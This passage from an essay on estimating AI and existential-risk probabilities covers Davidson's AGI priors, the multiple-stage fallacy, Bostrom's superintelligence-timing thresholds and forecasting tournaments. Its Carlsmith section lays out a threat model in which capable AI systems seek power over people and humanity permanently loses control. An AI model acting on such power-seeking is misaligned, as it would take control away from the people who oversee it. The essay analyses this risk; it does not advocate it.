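All those years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/365, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/67. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Anyone who put that chance much below 5% would mainly be relying on a belief that AGI had always looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

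To choose the first-trial probability, he compared AGI with other projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had set out to achieve, and the median time taken was 75 years. He thought it would be wrong to give such a field a very low chance of succeeding within a century, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives it a 25% chance. But inventions that transform work as much as AGI would seem to arrive less than once a century, which suggests a figure below 1/100. He preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 but called all these arguments fairly weak.

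We can also measure research by effort instead of time. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing rapidly, so he expected many more trials before 2036 than he would get by counting years.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
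|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The entries are his probabilities of AGI by 2036. He combined the versions, allowing for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, and reached a central estimate of 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to substitute their own.

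### What the trials leave out

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* contrasts this method with Ajeya Cotra's, which considers how AI works and uses the human brain to estimate what it would take to build a transformative system. Davidson deliberately ignored that kind of evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the explainer called his approach useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could be used to estimate those of later trials.

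Davidson accepted that research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, but argued that the model is still a reasonable way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require. To test this, he tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of the original model's, since by then all the steps but one might have been finished. This answers the objection that inventions take more than one step, but the result still depends on how difficult AGI looked in 1956, which is very hard to judge now.

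His 8% estimate is now mostly of historical interest. The model records only whether researchers have succeeded, so a year of dramatic progress that falls short of AGI counts the same as a year without progress. Assuming that nobody has yet met his definition, the years 2021 to 2025 add five failures, which lower the annual chance from 1/365 to 1/370 in the example with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The version based on computing power would also count additional computing that had not produced AGI as further failures.

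Most other evidence has pointed the other way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Language models largely drafted this RAND report under human direction. It also notes that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, but warns that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check any of these methods against.

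Davidson intended his figure as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence. Suppose you think the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. This would raise his central estimate from 8% to about 47%, and his high estimate from 18% to 69%. The answer would then depend as much on the factor of ten, which the model doesn't provide, as on the choice of first-trial probability.

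### Six steps to a catastrophe

Another way to estimate the probability of something unprecedented is to ask what would have to happen first. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) did this for the worry that people will lose control of advanced AI systems. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system might try to take control if it had the wrong goals.

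He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
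| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Laying the argument out in steps lets readers see which step they disagree about and how much it changes the final probability. Someone who accepts the other figures but thinks there is only a 10% chance that safe systems are much harder to build gets 1.3%. Someone who is certain of the first two steps and accepts the remaining figures gets about 10%.

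Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can shift the total this much. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and five to the last gives about 13%, and subtracting the same amounts gives 1.7%. Few people could say confidently that their credence in one of these claims was 40% and not 50%, so we can't use the model to choose between totals that differ several-fold.

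The product also covers only one route to disaster. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith's post introducing the report, pointed out that he treated the probability of his six steps as roughly the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. That is right only if other routes add very little. For example, AI systems might take power without first causing damage on the scale his fourth step requires. For someone who accepts his figures, 5% is a lower limit on that risk unless every route passes through all six steps.

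### Ten steps to transformative AI

Sceptics have used the same method to argue that advanced AI is a long way off. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) submitted *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Under the paper's strict interpretation of the contest's definition, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, taken to mean under $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale. Self-driving cars would not meet this definition even if they automated every driving job.

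"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten requirements. Researchers must find the right algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). Running costs must fall below $25 an hour (16%), someone must build cheap and capable robots (60%), and production of chips and electricity must expand enormously (46%). Progress must also avoid serious delay from regulation (70%), caution that AI encourages (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depressions (95%). Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

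The number of steps lowers this result more than the 16% probability that running costs will fall far enough. If that fall were certain, the overall probability would still be only 2.5%. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, close to the 61% for Carlsmith's six. Six steps at 58% each would give nearly 4%, about ten times as much as ten steps do. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they concern different events and dates, but comparing them shows how strongly the overall probability can depend on the number of steps someone divides the story into.

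Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their requirements are general enough to allow many different routes to AGI, and that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does, but also face a greater risk of war, because countries falling behind might attack.

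### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this way of reaching a low number the **multiple-stage fallacy**. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

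According to Yudkowsky, the most important mistake is failing to condition the later probabilities on success in the earlier stages. If Trump had already won four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to win the next two. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the original 2% might still have been reasonable, since many people found Trump's success surprising. The clearer error was to give him no better than an even chance at each remaining stage after he had got so far.

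We can see how much this matters in a simple example. Suppose a project has five technical steps. There is a 30% chance that the whole problem is easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 70% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 42% chance. Considered separately, every step has about a 58% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 6.5%. But the true chance of completing them all is

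0.3 × 0.95^5 + 0.7 × 0.42^5 = 24%.

If the first four steps succeed, the problem is probably easy, and the fifth has about a 91% chance of success. People tend to underestimate how much four successes would change their minds, because imagining them has less effect than seeing them happen.

Yudkowsky also warns against overlooking alternative routes and against habitually choosing probabilities near the middle of the scale. If people won't give any step more than 80%, the combined probability of ten steps can't exceed about 11%. The judges of the Open Philanthropy contest would need ten steps averaging between 79% and 92% to match their own estimates, and a list of probabilities that high looks overconfident even when it is correct.

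Yudkowsky never uses this style of reasoning and advises others to avoid it. That goes too far, since the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics would fail a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes without finding a likely one. He asked for more evidence about how well the method works before anyone labelled it a fallacy. In an online discussion of the dispute, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, reported that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it would be odd if the best forecasters relied on a method that usually failed.

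People can also go wrong by failing to multiply probabilities. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people neglect to do this when several independent events must all succeed. If ten locks each have a 90% chance of opening, the chance that they all open is about 35%, and many people would guess higher. Estimating each step separately helps to correct this, provided that every step is necessary and each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

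*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how looking for more routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. If someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 5% chance, the total is 40%, although none of them looks likely. With 1% each, it would be under 10%. The urn model takes the same form because it combines a small chance of disaster from each of 1,000 inventions. Nobody can tell from examining a new technology whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, but the first figure gives a 63% risk of a black ball and the second about 10%.

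## Expected value and break-even thresholds

For more than twenty years, Bostrom has used break-even thresholds, the probabilities at which a decision changes, to reach conclusions without settling how likely disaster is. His conclusions have varied widely, mainly because he counted different people. His early papers imply that a small reduction in existential risk would justify delaying technology for millions of years. In 2026 he calculated that launching superintelligence could increase people's life expectancy even if it would probably kill everyone.

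### Speed against safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom estimated that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 minds at a time. If each lived a hundred years, every second of delay would lose about 10^29 possible lives. If we count only biological humans, with ten billion around an average star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

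Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should put reducing extinction risk ahead of developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years, all equally good. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of having that future by more than one in 100 million. By the same reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions.

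The number of people cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies the loss on both sides. The threshold therefore depends only on how long the future could last, not on whether simulated minds are possible.

### A billion lives against a tiny chance

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; journal publication 2013) proposes a rule called **maxipok**, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral aims. It differs from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the action with the best worst case. No action can completely rule out extinction, so anyone following maximin would have to plan as if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom says would mean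 spending the remaining time enjoying ourselves.

To show how much a reduction in risk is worth, he first counts only people on Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time for another billion years, and each life lasts a century, there could be 10^16 more lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^8 lives on average, which he describes as a hundred times a million lives. On the same assumptions, reducing existential risk by one in ten million would break even with saving a billion people for certain.

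Bostrom's larger estimate, which includes simulated minds, is 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. He gives it only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves an expected 10^50 lives. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then save an expected 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion lives. Bostrom states the multiple as a hundred billion, or 10^11, which is too small by a factor of ten billion given his inputs.

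The paper seems to contain another slip. It equates 10^54 years of simulated life with 10^71 computer operations, but at 10^17 operations a second, 10^71 operations would give only 10^54 seconds. The number of operations is probably the mistake, because the other figures in the paper's footnotes imply about 3 × 10^19 stars like the Sun, each powering computers for five billion years. That is enough for nearly 10^79 operations, or about 10^54 years of simulated life.

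Neither error weakens Bostrom's conclusion, since the correct multiple is even larger. But if a ten-billion-fold error makes no difference, the conclusion hardly depends on the size of the future. It depends on whether an action reduces the risk by 10^-20, and nobody could measure an effect that small or distinguish it from an equally small increase. A separate problem, often called cluelessness, is whether we can know even the direction of our long-run effects. Bostrom suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved.

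### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's earlier short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows where such reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is 100 days, compared with a loss worth one day, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

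In "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal hands over his wallet because he maximises expected value and thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. However small a chance he gives the mugger of keeping his promise, the mugger can offer enough happy days to make giving up the wallet seem worthwhile. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal can't blame the result on the paradoxes of infinity.

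*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) points out that Pascal had a better reply earlier in the conversation. When the mugger raised the promised repayment from 100 livres to 20,000, Pascal answered that he was now much less likely to get it. If he had reasoned the same way about days of life, and thought the chance of receiving n days was never more than 1 in 2n, no promise could have been worth more than half a day to him. But it isn't obvious that his credence should keep falling that fast, because a mugger who really had magical powers might find a quintillion days as easy to provide as a quadrillion.

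In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value estimates, and the two consider how well this would protect him from future muggings.

The 2013 calculation has better support than the mugger's promise because astronomers can count stars, but there is no comparable evidence for a 10^-20 reduction in risk. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this gap. Its mugger asks a stranger in a pub for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magical powers.

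Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can reply that they don't need such small numbers. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he says these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk is 10% and a large international effort could remove a hundredth of it, the effort would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is 10,000 times the threshold for outweighing a billion lives, even if we count only people on Earth. But that threshold assumes humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger.

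### Whether the danger passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it. If every century is as dangerous as this one, people who survive this century will face the same danger in the next.

In the simplest version of his argument, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the value v. The expected value of the future is then

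v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and all the later ones we can expect. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion adds the same expected time regardless of how large the risk is. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that to 4.1. At 1%, the same proportional cut raises it from 99 to 99.1. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

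Reducing this century's existential risk by one percentage point is worth a century if the risk is 1% per century, but only five years if it is 20%. The reduction would be worth 10 million years, the figure given in "Astronomical Waste", only if the risk were about one in ten million per century.

People who think the risk is high now can get much larger values if they accept the **time of perils** hypothesis, which says the risk will soon fall to a very low level. In the examples below, the risk starts at 20% per century.

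| What happens to the risk | Centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| It stays at 20% | 0.1 |
| After 3 centuries, it falls to 1% | 1.3 |
| After 3 centuries, it falls to one in a million | 12,800 |
| After 21 centuries, it falls to one in a million | 230 |
| After 51 centuries, it falls to one in a million | 0.4 |

The gain is very large only if the risk falls soon and by a large amount. Bostrom has suggested that the risk might fall once humanity has survived certain inventions or settled other planets, but *High risk, low reward* concludes that this hypothesis is not well supported.

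*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It also disputes the 0.1% annual extinction risk used in the Stern Review on climate change, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested was at least ten times too high. Humanity could expect to survive 1,000 years at an annual risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect the average, 5,500 years, which is 5.5 times the pessimistic figure and just over half the optimistic one.

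Averaging has an even stronger effect on the time of perils. If you give a 1% chance to the third row of the table and 99% to the first, the expected gain is about 128 centuries, over a thousand times the gain at a constant risk. The expected gain stays below 0.2 centuries only if you give the third row less than about a 1 in 128,000 chance. Anyone who gives it a higher chance has to accept a large value for reducing the risk, even if nearly all of that value comes from a hypothesis they think is probably false. A 1% chance is much easier to take seriously than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion, but the reasoning has the same form.

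In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting three common mistakes pushes the value of reducing existential risk substantially below the leading estimates. He accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable, and his formula can give a large result. A tenth of a century with eight billion people alive at a time is equivalent to 800 million hundred-year lives.

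### Risky surgery

In 2003, Bostrom sketched a different calculation for someone who cares only about people already alive. On this view, extinction is bad because each living person would lose perhaps 40 years of life. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some of us might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, we also have a reason to want it soon. We would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

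*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works through the expected value of building superintelligence in detail. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people are not safe without superintelligence either. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as simulations and aliens.

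He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everybody. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. More generally, it has to be below

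1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0),

where m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so the fraction compares the value of the life people have now with the value of the life they might get.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. Many people also value extra years less when they already have plenty. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. The last three rows below apply Bostrom's figures for these effects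 to the same choice between now and never.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with extra years also worth less to people who have many | 61% |

### How long to wait

These thresholds are much too high if launching later is also possible. A patient who is certain to die without surgery would accept a 90% risk of dying in it, but should still wait a month if a better surgeon is about to arrive.

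Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die every year in the meantime. His formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If the risk falls by a proportion g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) For example, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, and so of losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which costs them about the same.

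The table gives the threshold and the best delay for several starting risks, using the basic model without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
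| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate. They are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The top row has the uncomfortable implication that if research is hardly helping, people should accept a 50% risk of extinction immediately.

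Discounting can move the launch date earlier or later. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold in the 10% row from 19% to 15%, because the extra centuries count for less. If life would be ten times as good, the same rate raises the threshold to 32%, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

Still, at that discount rate and pace of research, this threshold cannot exceed 34%, however much better life might become. People who wait will probably still get the reward, so a larger reward also increases the value of making the launch safer. Pascal could not wait, because the mugger was about to leave.

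In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can test the actual system, then slows as they run out of easier problems. Suppose the risk from AGI is 20% when the system is ready, halves in the first six months, and then falls by only 2% a year. Pausing for the first six months would remove ten percentage points of risk, while each person would have about a 1% chance of dying during the wait. Pausing for another year would remove only 0.2 points, with a 2.5% chance of dying. Bostrom finds that the best pause here is often a few months or years, and that it can be worth hurrying towards AGI to reach this productive period sooner.

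This advice assumes that researchers learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. It also requires developers to stop when competition is most intense. Bostrom says that the leading developer's advantage is at most a few months, which limits how long it could pause alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar limit by assuming that a rival would need 12 months to catch up. In its full-speed scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75%. The risk is concentrated near the end, and if the final rate continued, the chance of catastrophe within a single month would be about 70%. This supports pausing late, but leaves little room for error in judging when to stop.

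*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates a threshold for states, the level of risk above which pausing is in a state's own interest. If the risk is below both states' thresholds, each fears being overtaken more than it fears a catastrophe, and both race. A leading country that is likely to win may still pause if it fears catastrophe enough.

If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, it is better to let the launch date depend on the results than to fix it in advance. In Bostrom's example, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. One test at the start would lower the average to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, which helps only if the people in charge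 are willing to act on the results.

### Whose threshold

Different people would choose different launch dates. In the basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch when the risk reaches 48%, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait until it reaches 11%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

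He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early to be useful, move the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, does not think this disclaimer is enough. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which Bostrom would promote the bold claim that we should hurry but, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he was only calculating what follows from one moral view. Bostrom openly states the restriction to existing people near the start of the paper and again in its conclusion. Häggström answers that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postponing the one that includes future generations.

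Häggström also doubts that the models capture what people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and he doesn't expect them to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He proposes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In a 2016 book, he wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking the 2013 calculation literally.

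In an online discussion that Bostrom joined, some readers objected that he had neglected other ways to extend life. He does consider a fall in death rates before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. If ordinary medicine gave people 200 years instead of 40, the launch threshold in the 10% row would fall from 19% to about 4%. Other readers pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, even the original 97% threshold would fall to 49%.

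One reader pointed to a footnote where x can stand for the fraction of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Under the first formula, it would then also be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

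Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The formula shows only that, on the given assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at risks below 97%, and it leaves out how the gains and losses are shared. He also suggested that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. This answers the charge that he endorsed a 97% risk, but in his later models, launching can still be the best choice at risks that most people would consider intolerable. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

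Critics in the discussion also objected to ignoring future people in a decision that could prevent them from existing. Bostrom answered that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse a moral view that counts only people alive now. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had planned a similar analysis that included future generations, but postponed it because the paper was already too long.

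Even a modest concern for future generations can change the best delay considerably. One reader altered the basic model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this change would extend the best delay from about 9 years to 22 and reduce the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

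## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and the record so far

A break-even threshold helps only if people can tell whether the real probability is above or below it. Bostrom and several others have published their own estimates, and since 2022 researchers have also collected estimates from forecasters, specialists and the public. We now know the answers to a few of the short-term questions.

### Published estimates

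In 1997 Bostrom forecast that superintelligence had a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years. That period ends in 2037, or in 2038 if we count from his last revision of the paper. Most of the other well-known figures concern disasters. Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, based partly on the doomsday argument. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave our civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six.

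| Writer | Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1997) | Superintelligence arrives | More than 50% | 2037 or 2038 |
| Leslie (1996) | Humanity dies out | 30% | About 2500 |
| Bostrom (2002) | Existential disaster | At least 25% | 2100 |
| Rees (2003) | Our present civilisation ends | At least 50% | 2100 |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe | About 17% | 2120 |

These figures are hard to compare. Leslie's covers five centuries, so if the risk were constant it would be about 7% per century, well below the others. Rees was writing about civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying. Bostrom gave no end date in 2002 and applied his figure to this century in a later summary. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036 cover still other events and dates.

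Bostrom himself suggested that publication bias might explain such alarming numbers, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. Suppose, for example, that 50 out of 1,000 scholars put the risk at 30% and the other 950 put it at 1%, and that one in five of the worried scholars writes a book but only one in a hundred of the others does. About half the books would then put the risk at 30%, although the scholars' average estimate would be under 2.5%. Bostrom still found it unsettling that the people who had studied the question seemed to agree that the danger was serious.

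The superintelligence forecast is the only one in the table with a deadline in the next few decades. Its outcome can favour one forecaster over another, though it can't show that either one's probability was right. Suppose a sceptic gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it does, Bostrom will have given the outcome at least five times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome at least 1.8 times the probability Bostrom did.

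Forecasts of extinction are harder to score because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecaster who put the chance of extinction by then at 1% over one who put it at 50%, but only by about two to one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can avoid relying on people who write books about disaster by asking a wider group. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on questions that resolved within about two years. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

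The tournament had four stages, designed to expose participants to opposing arguments. As Clancy describes it, they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

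The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. They hoped that success at these tasks would be an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results of a tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

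| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the last column shows that their extinction estimates differed by similar factors for both risks, and their catastrophe estimates by much smaller factors. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the experts gave a catastrophe about a 30% chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about 11%. Much of their disagreement may therefore have been about whether a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people would go on to kill everyone.

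People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. That would be surprising if each estimate depended only on facts about one technology. It suggests that the estimates also reflected participants' general views on how fragile humanity is, or their willingness to believe in unprecedented events.

Even the order of the risks is disputed. Ord's figures make existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 30 times as likely as one from nuclear war. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 200, though part of the difference may come from Ord's wider definition, which includes permanent collapse.

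The tournament did not remove the selection problem either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter in an online discussion of the results suggested that specialists willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas. We can't tell from the published medians how much this selection raised the experts' estimates.

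### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this makes sense if people with limited time and patience looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when nobody could soon prove them wrong. They argue that the result would be more puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing weak evidence.

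People who start from different priors still disagree after making the same update, so a lasting gap does not by itself show a failure of reasoning. But the participants barely changed their views, and that needs explaining. A possible innocent explanation is that many of them already knew the main arguments and had no reason to update on hearing them again.

Karger and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. I find the first weak, because we would expect the same pattern from someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only after several more decades of progress. The second is stronger, because it means these participants misjudged opinions they had spent months reading.

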